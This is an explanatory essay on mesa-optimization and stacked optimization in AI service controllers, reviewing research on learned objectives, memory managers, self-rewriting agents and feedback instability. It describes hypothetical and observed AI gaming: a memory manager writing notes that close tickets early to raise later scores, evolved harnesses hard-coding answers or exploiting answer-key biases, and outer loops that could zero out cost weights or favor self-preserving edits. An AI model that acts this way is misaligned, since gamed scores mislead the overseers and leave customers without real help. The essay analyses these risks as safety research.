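Here θ denotes the network's parameters and π a policy. In the first line, training selects parameters by how well the resulting policy scores on the developers' objective, O_base. In the second, the network follows whichever policy is best by its own objective, O_mesa. This mesa-objective affects training only through behavior, so training can't select between two objectives that lead to the same actions.

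For example, suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that aims for light and one that aims to press the button will behave identically, even if the reward is for light. The support company could have the same problem. Its orchestrator might search for plans that leave no unanswered questions in a ticket. This works well while answering questions is the only way to clear them. If the company later lets the orchestrator edit tickets, deleting the questions would also leave none unanswered.

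Training may even favor such stand-ins, which Hubinger and colleagues call proxies, because a system with a proxy doesn't have to work out at run time what leads to reward. For example, evolution gave people a direct dislike of pain, so a child doesn't have to calculate that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children. Time limits discourage search, but if a controller learns to search anyway, they favor a simple proxy over a full representation of what its developers rewarded.

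The Sokoban network shows a small difference of this kind. Its training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the numbers in its plans didn't account for length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because a short path connects the box to the target sooner. The researchers used this knowledge to get it to take the longer of two paths. They describe the difference as benign, since the network still tries to solve the puzzle.

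A learned objective can also be very narrow. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest case, an unknown rule multiplies each item by a fixed matrix to produce the next. The researchers found evidence that the trained networks estimate this matrix, Φ, by reducing the error

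L(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖next item − Φ × current item‖²

over the items seen so far. Gradient descent during training had thus produced a network that does something like gradient descent of its own. But its objective is only to fit the current sequence. It gives the network no reason to stay in operation or to influence anyone. An orchestrator might likewise learn to search for the best order of steps within one job and have no preference about anything beyond it.

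Engineers can also build the search in. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) put a solver for a similar fitting problem into the layers of a language model and trained versions with up to a billion parameters on SlimPajama, a large collection of text. The solver can take more steps on some inputs than on others. MesaNet shows that built-in optimization can work in a language model. It isn't evidence that training discovers search, because its designers supplied both the solver and the form of its objective. Building search into an orchestrator might similarly let engineers specify the search objective or train that objective directly. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a trained objective could still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

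Finally, a network may fail to act on the result of its own search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's network had the winning move in its middle layers but proposed a different one. Its look-ahead was working normally, and in 97 percent of these puzzles, its estimate of its winning chances was higher for the correct move. Most of the missed moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually proposed quiet, safer moves instead. Shifting its internal activity away from this preference for safety let it solve 72 percent of the puzzles.

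An orchestrator could have a similar mixture of search and habit. Engineers who found a search procedure inside one would still need to test what it was searching for and whether the result determined the orchestrator's actions. A habit that overrides a bad plan could also hide the search from anyone who watched only the orchestrator's behavior, until a new situation or further training weakened the habit.

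## Memory managers and influence over later tasks

A memory manager saves notes that the service reads during later jobs, whereas most routers and orchestrators save nothing when a job ends. When the support service's memory manager saves a line about a missing font, it changes the input the router and worker models receive the next time this customer writes. Its choices can therefore affect its own later scores, whether or not anyone intended this.

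### Writing, retrieving and deleting

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. To write, a language model picks out facts worth keeping and saves each as a short entry. Managing means correcting, merging and deleting entries. To read, the software typically turns the new request and the stored entries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the entries closest to the request.

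Managing memory is easy to get wrong. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who adopts a dog named Buddy and later mentions adopting a second, Scout. An untrained manager treated this as a contradiction and replaced Buddy with Scout. The paper's trained manager combined the two facts in one entry.

For each new fact, the Memory-R1 manager can add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing. During the manager's training, the software applies its choice and passes the updated memory to a frozen model, which answers a question. The manager receives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to label the right operation. The researchers also trained the answering model, and they used only 152 questions for training. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the system scored 45.0 on F1, a measure of word overlap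 with the correct answers. Mem0, an untrained system with the same four operations, scored 30.4.

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) spreads the reward over a whole document, whereas in Memory-R1 it follows a single operation. MemAgent's model reads 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time and rewrites a 1,024-token memory after each chunk. The reward for the final answer counts toward every rewrite. The larger of the paper's two models answered 80 percent of questions correctly on texts of 7,000 tokens and 71 percent on texts of 3.5 million.

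### Memory-R2 and credit across sessions

Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, trained a memory manager on conversations of up to 32 sessions. This is difficult, they write, because "memory turns the agent's past actions into part of its future environment." The usual training algorithm makes several attempts at the same conversation and reinforces the choices in the better ones. But if one attempt records a customer's software version wrongly in session 3, it may score badly in session 9 because of that entry, even if it handles session 9 well.

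Memory-R2 therefore adds branching runs like those of the orchestrator E³-ORCH. It picks some sessions at random, restores the memory from just before each one, and reruns the session several times. The reward is

R = F1 − λ × excess memory

where excess memory is the amount by which the memory exceeds a set fraction of the conversation's length, divided by that length. A λ of 0.3 worked best. If the allowed fraction were one half, a memory of 6,000 tokens for a 10,000-token conversation would have an excess of 0.1, and the penalty would be 0.03.

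With a 7-billion-parameter model in every role, Memory-R2 scored 50.6 on LoCoMo, compared with 43.1 for Memory-R1. It learned from only two conversations but had to start with short ones, so the researchers raised the session limit from 8 to 16 and then 32. When they trained on 32 sessions from the start, F1 peaked at 0.47 and fell to 0.27, and the share of needed evidence missing from memory rose from under 10 percent to over 70 percent. Yan and colleagues attribute the collapse to early mistakes that spread through later sessions.

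*Uni-Mem* (Xia, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, assigns credit more precisely. It trains one model both to maintain the memory and to search it. The training method traces each test question back to the moments when the manager stored or changed the relevant evidence, and it penalizes a failed search only if the memory held enough to answer. An AI judge marked 88.8 percent of Uni-Mem's answers on LoCoMo correct, compared with 77.9 percent for Memory-R2 with the same answering model.

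These managers learn to make choices that help much later, but they train on fixed recordings of conversations. A manager can improve its memory, but it can't change what the user says next or which questions come up. A deployed manager can influence both, because its notes shape the replies and the replies shape what customers do. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) comes closer to deployment, using a learned controller that retrieves, merges and forgets entries while an agent works through a series of tasks.

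### A note that pays off later

Suppose the support service's memory manager can write a note at the end of each ticket, advising the next model to close the customer's next ticket after one reply. Each ticket normally scores 5 points. Writing a note takes time and lowers the current ticket's score by 1 point. A note from the previous ticket adds 2 points because tickets that close early count as solved, but it doesn't help the customer.

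| | No note last time | Note last time |
|---|---|---|
| Write no note now | 5 | 7 |
| Write a note now | 4 | 6 |

Writing a note lowers the current ticket's score by one point in either column. A learner that receives credit only within each ticket will therefore learn never to write notes, and it will score 5 every time. A manager that always writes notes scores 6 on every ticket after the first. If it writes them on a fraction p of tickets, its long-run average is 5 − p + 2p = 5 + p, so writing more notes always raises the average.

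A learner that also counts the next ticket's score, with weight γ, gains 2γ − 1 from each note, so it will write notes if γ is more than one half. A company could prevent this by setting γ to zero, but that would also discourage useful notes with the same payoffs. For example, recording that a customer runs version 8.2 takes time now and helps only later. Researchers extend credit across sessions to encourage notes like this, but the score alone can't distinguish them from the other sort.

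Setting γ to zero may also fail if the company has another process that selects among managers. Suppose it runs twenty copies with slightly different parameters and each month replaces the worst with copies of the best. A copy that happens to write notes all the time will average 6, so the monthly comparison will favor it and the habit will spread without any copy having to plan for later tickets.

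### The experiments of Krueger and colleagues

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with small simulated learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. They define an incentive as present when a behavior would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up the behavior more often than chance, even with enough capacity and training, and revealed if it would.

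In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating costs 0.5 now and adds 1 to the next reward. Always defecting earns −0.5 per step, and always cooperating earns 0. Doubling these rewards and adding 6 gives the scores in the note example, where writing a note corresponds to cooperating. The researchers trained the agents to maximize only the present reward, so an agent passes if it mostly defects.

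Ordinary learners nearly always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, including their learned parameters, and randomly adjusts the learning settings. The rewards stayed the same, but many agents now failed by learning to cooperate. Failures were most common with large populations and frequent copying.

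Part of the explanation is that an outer loop can look further ahead than the learners inside it. When Krueger and colleagues substituted an outer loop that maximized total reward over each interval, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training caused failures even with one-step intervals. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it's already collecting the benefit when the outer loop scores it. Similarly, a company that checked its memory managers on a single ticket would usually see 6 from the habitual note-writers and 5 from the rest.

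This correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. From a specially chosen starting point, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs despite giving no weight to the future. It tended to repeat its previous action, so most of its experience of cooperating came right after it had cooperated. Without that starting point, it always learned to defect.

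### Swapping contexts and other remedies

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A manager that wrote a note would then move to other customers, and a competitor would collect the 2 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although groups of ten with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Swapping also stopped the Q-learning failures.

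Swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. Showing readers a topic always increased their interest in it, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions improve faster, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Swapping had little effect on these changes, and the researchers think this is because the copies became so different that good recommendations in one were bad in another. A support company might have the same trouble if it rotated memory managers between accountants and students.

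*MONA* (2025) suggests a remedy that might keep the useful notes. It trains an agent on short-term reward plus the approval of an overseer who considers long-term effects. The overseer could approve the note about version 8.2 and reject the note about closing tickets early. In the paper's experiments, agents trained this way did better on what the designers wanted but worse on the measured reward. The method depends on the overseer understanding what a note will do.

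Outer loops that select memory systems already exist. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026) had GPT-5 write memory systems as code. Their software scored each system by how well an agent used its stored experience on later tasks, and it usually built on high-scoring systems that it hadn't tried often. The search was thus designed to select memory systems for their effects on later tasks. The tasks were household simulations and games from a fixed set, so a memory system could raise its score by storing useful experience but not by making the next task easier.

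Nobody appears to have repeated the prisoner's dilemma test with a language model as the memory manager. The closest evidence is in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which found that language-model agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories, and that some memories led to reward hacking during use. These findings don't show an agent choosing what to store in order to raise its later scores.

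### Errors that copy themselves

Memory can also repeat a mistake that benefits nobody. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task resembles a stored one, agents tend to produce a similar output, including its errors. If the agent stores the new output, it adds another bad example for later tasks. The researchers compared four rules for what to store, with success rates in percent:

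| What the agent stores | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Whatever an AI judge approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Whatever passes a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new. Deleting records that had led to poor results helped only if those results were judged well. In the network task, deleting them raised success from 63.3 to 67.7 percent with the strict check but lowered it from 60.7 to 53.1 percent with the AI judge. The support company, which judges results by whether customers go quiet, could easily delete its best records.

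A bad entry may return after it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction. Suppose the support service stores a rule that reinstalling the program fixes printing faults. Worker models follow it, and the service records what they did. If an engineer deletes the rule, a model that later summarizes those records may infer it again.

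In the researchers' alternative, the system keeps the records but writes new advice for each task and discards it afterward. On simulated household tasks, agents using Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7 percent of the time when they discarded the advice and 26.7 percent when they stored it. Discarding also helped in the other three comparisons, by 3 to 12 points. The evidence for the full cycle is weaker because Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules, which don't establish that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

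An error that keeps coming back might look like something the system is trying to preserve. But copying is enough to explain it, and the error can persist even while it lowers the system's scores. If notes about closing tickets early filled the support service's memory, an engineer could try to find out why by intervening. These are the results one would expect:

| Intervention | Copied error | Habit favored by selection | Pursuit of higher later scores |
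|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the notes and all records they influenced | Notes stop, unless the original mistake recurs | Notes return | Notes return |
| End the notes' benefit and tell the frozen manager | Notes continue | Notes continue | Notes stop |
| Block the notes but leave another way to affect later tickets | Nothing replaces them | Nothing replaces them | The manager uses the other way |

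The cooperating agents in the prisoner's dilemma belong in the middle column. Each agent's policy was a single number, the probability of defecting, so it couldn't contain a plan or a representation of later rewards. The experiment therefore shows that selection can produce behavior that sacrifices present reward for future reward without producing a mesa-optimizer. A language model serving as memory manager could represent its later scores, and the same selection might favor one that searched for ways to raise them, but we can't estimate how likely that is from agents this simple.

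## Controllers that tune other controllers

A memory manager affects later tasks only through its notes, but the support company's tuner can change the other controllers directly, as it does when it resets the router's threshold at night. This is stacked optimization: an inner controller acts, and an outer loop changes that controller and keeps whatever scores better. If H is everything the tuner may change and S(H) is the resulting score, the tuner looks for

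H* = argmax over H of S(H)

H could include much more than a threshold. The tuner might rewrite an orchestrator's prompt, or the code that decides when to call which model. A threshold set in steps of 0.01 has 101 possible values, while the number of possible programs has no practical limit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such changes to the scaffolding around a model from changes to the model's parameters. Scaffolding changes are usually faster to make and easier to undo.

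### Networks that train other networks

Engineers usually train neural networks with an update rule that people designed. A common one is Adam, which adjusts each parameter using running averages of its past gradients. A learned optimizer is a network that takes over this job. At each step, it computes

new parameters = old parameters − f(gradients, losses and other statistics; θ)

where θ stands for the learned optimizer's own parameters. The inner loop repeats this step to train a target network. The outer loop adjusts θ so that target networks end up making fewer errors.

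In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a learned optimizer on about 6,000 small machine-learning tasks. Their outer loop made small random changes to the optimizer's parameters θ, measured how well each version trained its networks, and moved θ toward the better versions. On average, the learned optimizer beat Adam when Adam used the same settings for every task. It did about as well as hand-designed optimizers whose settings were modestly tuned for each task.

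The researchers then used the learned optimizer to train new learned optimizers from scratch, a task unlike any in its own training. It made no progress until they capped the size of the gradients, as they had when using Adam. It then kept pace with Adam for 10,000 outer steps, after which performance worsened. Metz and colleagues suggest that the learned optimizer needed longer inner runs in its own training.

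*Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a follow-up experiment that did not use Adam. Ten learned optimizers started with random parameters and trained one another. About every three hours, the software compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that was training it. At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, meaning that their errors grew without limit. After some days they were as good as Adam with a fixed setting, and they trained one another faster as a result. By the end of the run, which took ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores, they outperformed Adam on the training tasks even when Adam's step size was tuned for each task. The optimizers improved themselves, but people had chosen the tasks, the measure of error and the rule for keeping the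 better one.

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, studied why learned optimizers often diverge on runs longer than the ones they were trained on. In their simplified model, an optimizer that steps slightly uphill in some direction multiplies its error in that direction by a constant factor at every step. Growth of 0.1 percent per step makes the error 1.35 times as large after 300 steps, which is easy to miss, but about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps. They added a conventional update to the learned one, so that the total still points downhill when the learned part is slightly wrong. They also penalized large values of θ and rescaled the output. Their optimizer, trained on a single small network, worked on a transformer with 175 times as many parameters and for five times as many steps.

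Learned optimizers have since come to need much less compute to train, but they haven't replaced hand-designed ones. Training VeLO, the strongest earlier one, took the equivalent of 4,000 months on one Google TPU chip. *PyLO* (2025) found it competitive with Adam on runs of 150,000 steps, while another learned optimizer did much worse. However, VeLO failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained a learned optimizer in 4.5 GPU hours on four tiny-image classification tasks. It was competitive with a well-tuned version of Adam at training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than those it was trained on. Moudgil and colleagues still describe practical adoption as limited. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the makers of large models such as GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4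 have moved to Muon, a hand-designed optimizer.

### Programs that rewrite agents

AutoML (automated machine learning) automates design choices that engineers would otherwise make by hand. In architecture search, for example, a program proposes layouts for a neural network, trains each one and uses its accuracy to decide what to try next. Researchers now use language models to search for designs of whole agents in a similar way. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes the usual loop of choosing earlier designs from an archive, having a model write a new one, testing it, and adding it to the archive with its score.

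*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS, 2024) introduced Meta Agent Search. A model reads an archive of earlier agents, describes a new one in words, checks twice that the design is new, and writes it as code. The software then tests the agent on validation data, and the model gets up to five attempts to fix any errors. A related system, AFlow, searches over workflows (sequences of model calls) by growing a tree of edited versions.

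In ADAS, the model that writes new agents never improves, however good the agents become. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agents write new versions of themselves. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead. It starts with an archive containing one coding agent. At each step, it picks an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent analyzes logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

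After 80 steps, the success rate on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. When a fixed agent wrote all the changes, as in ADAS, the gains soon tapered off. The improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search hadn't used, the original agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

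These agents still followed a fixed procedure for deciding what kind of improvement to look for. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable too. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the system's score rose from 0 to 0.71, though the initial 0 came from answers in the wrong format. On designing rewards for a simulated robot, it rose from 0.06 to 0.37. With the improvement procedure frozen, the scores reached only 0 and 0.21. The system had added a lasting memory and a record of its own performance to the procedure. The new procedure also worked better in an unrelated domain, grading mathematical proofs.

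Other 2026 systems search over the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model, including the orchestration layer. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, search for better harnesses using the code, scores and full logs of every earlier attempt. A typical run tested about 60 harnesses. On text classification, the winning harness averaged 48.6 percent, compared with 40.9 percent for the best hand-designed one, and gave the model less than a quarter as much extra text to read.

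In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had one frozen model both use a harness and rewrite it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness grew from 49 lines to 430 over five rounds and gained features such as an independent review of the model's work. It scored about 5 points higher than the original on new tasks, matching Codex, the harness OpenAI's engineers built. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna produced a harness that scored below the original.

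### How much of the improvement carries over

A harness can score higher because it fits the test tasks, because it uses more computation or because its design is better. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separated these causes for three search methods, including Meta-Harness. They gave the original harness as much computation as the evolved one, and they removed any shortcuts they detected from the evolved one. They then calculated

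overfitting = S(evolved) − S(evolved without shortcuts)

extra computation = S(original with more computation) − S(original)

Whatever remains is the most that better design could explain. In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54 percent of it on average and extra computation for 14 percent. The mix depended heavily on the task:

| Task and model | Gain in points | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
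|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks, Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics questions, Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Creative associations, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.9 | 0% | 49% | 51% |
| Software repair, Qwen3-30B | 33.3 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

In the household tasks, the harness grew from 66 lines to 503 and included a list of 47 objects and their likely locations. It solved every task without calling the language model. On the mathematics questions, several searches found that one answer choice was correct unusually often. A support company's tuner could similarly replace the worker models with canned replies to last month's tickets.

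Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested evolved harnesses on 34 command-line tasks held out from the search. Average success was 63.2 percent, the same as with the original harness. On the full set of tasks, where the search could use the tests, five attempts with the original harness solved 82 percent and five attempts with successive evolved harnesses solved 79 percent. But rewriting the harness helped a great deal in the long, unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could revise its harness as it played, and 43.3 when it could revise only its approach to the game. Wang and colleagues point out that these games left more room for improvement and gave detailed feedback.

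### Picking the winner of a noisy comparison

Even without shortcuts, an outer loop tends to overestimate the configuration it selects. Suppose the tuner tests 100 configurations that are all equally good, and random variation between tickets gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest will be on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 5 points better than it is. With 10 configurations the error would be about 3 points, and with 1,000 about 6.5.

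If the configurations really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let their true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner's measured lead then averages 5.6 points, but the genuine share is

1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

or about 1.1 points. Measuring the winner again on fresh tickets would reveal this. Without a new measurement, the inflated score can also block later improvements. In the case where all 100 are equally good, the tuner might record the winner's 5 points as the score to beat. A new configuration that was truly 2 points better would then have only about a 7 percent chance of replacing it.

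This kind of error occurs in real searches. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the winner's score became more inflated as a search over prompts or programs tried more candidates. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an outer loop designed reward functions for other learners. The best candidate from an evolutionary search scored 0.707, and the best from random search scored 0.610. In a retest of three finalists from each method, the best scores were 0.596 for the evolutionary search and 0.632 for random search. Noise explains why the evolutionary finalists' scores fell but not why all three random finalists' scores rose, so differences between the two rounds of testing may also have affected the results.

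More detailed feedback can make the problem worse. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) compared harnesses' scores on the questions used to select them with their scores on new questions. The gap was 2.0 points when the model writing the harnesses couldn't see the questions, and 3.2 points when it got the most detailed feedback. The share of the advantage on the selection questions that carried over to new questions fell from 0.54 to 0.30. Hand-written harnesses showed no gap.

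### Whether stacking creates new goals

In all these experiments, someone specified the outer objective. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't edit its tests or its rule for choosing parents, and both also stayed fixed in the main *Hyperagents* experiments. A second tuner that adjusts the first according to the same score adds more search but no new objective. These systems are meta-optimizers, meaning their assigned task is to optimize, so their searching isn't evidence of a mesa-optimizer.

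Selection can favor properties that nobody specified. Metz and colleagues tested their learned optimizer on the function ½(x − y)², which is zero wherever x = y. Starting from (3, 1), Adam would go to the nearest such point, (2, 2). The learned optimizer also moved toward the line x = y, but it kept going toward (0, 0), although nothing in the function favors small numbers. The outer loop had selected it for low error on new data, and small parameters often help with that. This learned preference is mild, and the designers found it with a simple test. They mention an earlier suggestion that learned optimizers could cause AI systems to drift from their makers' aims, but they saw no immediate danger in their own work.

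Noise alone can also produce an unintended preference. Suppose 50 of the tuner's configurations treat similar customers consistently, so their scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The other 50 are erratic, with a standard deviation of 4. If all 100 have the same true score, the highest-scoring one will be erratic about 99 percent of the time, and the company would get unpredictable service. An outer loop will also tend to exploit any flaw in the score it optimizes.

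Systems that rewrite themselves add another kind of selection, because an agent that breaks its own editing tools can't produce descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive rule therefore favors changes that preserve the ability to make further changes. Agents don't need to represent self-preservation as a goal for the result to look like it. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system that judges an agent by the scores of all its descendants. This could reward habits that help only in later generations, as some outer loops did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments on hidden incentives.

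The argument that someone wrote the objective would fail if the outer loop could edit its own scoring rule. Suppose a configuration earns 0.80 for solved tickets and loses 0.10 for cost. An outer loop that could set the weight on cost to zero would raise the score from 0.70 to 0.80 without improving any reply. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment even under a fixed scoring rule if the tests leave out something people care about, such as safety. They found no harmful behavior in the agents they evolved.

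### Short descriptions and search

The information-funnel conjecture holds that when an outer loop can pass only a short description to the controller it designs, the controller will tend to be a compact procedure for working out what to do, because a list of what to do would be too long. Evolution is similar, because a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a human brain and so has to specify a brain that can learn.

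Suppose the tuner has to tell the router which of eight models to use for each of 1,000 kinds of ticket. Picking one of eight takes 3 bits, so the full table takes 3,000 bits. If the tuner can send only 1,000 bits, the table will cover a third of the kinds. The instruction "estimate each model's success rate, subtract its cost, pick the highest" covers them all in fewer than 600 bits, and it describes a search. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that training favors compact solutions, but here the limit is on what the tuner can send, and the controller itself may be very large. If the controller is a language model, it can already estimate success rates to some extent, so one line in its prompt might be enough to start a search. A small router would need to get those estimates from somewhere else.

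There is some evidence that outer loops produce inner searches. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine came to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best, a search that wasn't written into the original agent. This arguably makes the evolved agent a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense. It selects by the other model's judgment, which can differ from the benchmark's tests. But the search is in ordinary code, which an engineer can read and change. The system also had no tight limit on the length of its code, so this result doesn't show that such a limit caused the search to emerge.

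Xu limited how many lines the model could add in each round, from 500 in the first to 100 in the fifth. In earlier trial runs without a limit, the harness had accumulated patterns that held only for individual tasks. This supports the part of the conjecture about lists. Lee and colleagues suggest that code itself has a similar effect, because coding models tend to write coherent algorithms rather than brittle, hard-coded answers. But their method produced the household harness with its list of 47 objects, so writing in code is not enough to prevent hard-coding.

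The main weakness of the conjecture is that a compact rule need not involve search. "Always use the cheap model" is shorter than any instruction to compare models, and the tuner will select it if the cheap model scores well on most tickets. Some routers trained on unbalanced labels learned almost exactly that rule. A fair test would need tasks so varied that no single fixed choice does well. Researchers could then run the same tuner with limits of 20, 100 and 500 lines and count how often the resulting controllers compare options before they act.

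## Unstable feedback that resembles purpose

A tuner can wreck a working service without searching for anything or rewarding anything harmful. Ordinary feedback can cause regular swings if it corrects too strongly or too late. Suppose traffic to the support company's strong model swings from far too much to far too little every hour, and the swings come back after an engineer evens them out by hand. She could easily think the software is trying to cause them, because they are regular and persistent and hurt the same customers each time.

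### Gain and delay

Feedback control means measuring a result, comparing it with a target and making a correction. The error is the difference between the result and the target, and the gain is the size of the correction relative to the error. Suppose the strong model should receive 400 messages every ten minutes, and the router shifts traffic whenever it receives more or fewer. If e(t) is the excess in period t and k is the gain, then with up-to-date measurements

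e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t)

A gain of 1 removes the error in one step. A gain of 1.2 overshoots by a fifth, but the error still shrinks quickly, from 100 to −20 to 4.

If the measurements arrive one period late, the router corrects an error that may no longer exist:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1)

These are the errors after a surge of 100 extra messages in a service that had been on target:

| Period | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
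|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | −20 |
| 3 | 0 | −100 | −140 |
| 4 | −25 | −100 | −116 |
| 5 | −25 | 0 | 52 |
| 6 | −13 | 100 | 191 |
| 12 | −2 | 100 | 333 |

At k = 1, the excess is gone by period 2. But the router is still responding to the 100 extra messages it measured in period 1, so the strong model gets 100 too few in period 3. The cycle repeats every six periods, or once an hour. When k is above 1/4, the error oscillates, and the swings change in size by a factor of √k each period. They die out at k = 0.5 and grow by about 10 percent per period at k = 1.2.

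In a real service the swings in traffic would eventually stop growing, because the router can't send fewer than zero messages. Traffic would then keep swinging between its limits. Engineers call this kind of self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle.

### A tuner that keeps raising the gain

Suppose the router starts with a safe gain of 0.2, and demand changes at random by about 20 messages per period. The typical error, measured as a standard deviation, is then

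20 × √[(1 + k) / (k(1 − k)(2 + k))]

The company adds a simple tuner that raises k by 0.1 every night if the day's typical error was above 25 messages. Its designer assumed that a persistent error means the router is correcting too weakly.

| Gain | Typical error in messages |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 54 |
| 1.0 | Grows without limit |

The tuner seems to work for the first few nights. But no gain can bring the error below about 31, so the tuner never stops raising the gain. Once the gain k passes 0.5, each increase makes the error larger, which triggers another increase. On the eighth night k reaches 1 and the loop becomes unstable.

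The records would show a component that made the service worse night after night and responded with more of the same changes. Yet this tuner doesn't compare options and gains nothing from the swings. The company's original tuner optimizes more, scoring several hundred combinations of settings, and would probably have prevented this failure by stopping near 0.5.

### Adaptive control and the X-15

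Engineers began building second loops of this sort in the 1950s, mainly for aircraft. A gain that suits dense air is too weak at high altitude, where the control surfaces have little to push against. Adaptive control adjusts the controller during the flight. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the basic method to a 1958 proposal that became known as the MIT rule:

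dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ

Here θ is a setting of the controller, e is the gap between the aircraft's response and the desired response, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. If the error is 3 and raising θ by one unit would add 2 to it, the rule lowers θ at a rate of 6γ. This is continuous gradient descent on ½e². Engineers soon found that the rule could make a system unstable, especially when there was a long lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting.

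The adaptive control system on the third X-15, an American rocket plane, followed a different rule. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, then held the gain near that point. NASA considered the plane superior to the two fixed-gain X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. But the system had to detect the small oscillation to work. Large commands could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so the system kept raising the gain when it should have lowered it. On two flights, the pilot briefly lost control of the plane's roll.

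On November 15, 1967, the plane broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, an untested motor in a scientific experiment began arcing and disturbed the plane's electrical system. The plane later drifted off its heading and entered a spin. Adams came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system entered a limit cycle that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The plane began to break up 17 seconds after that.

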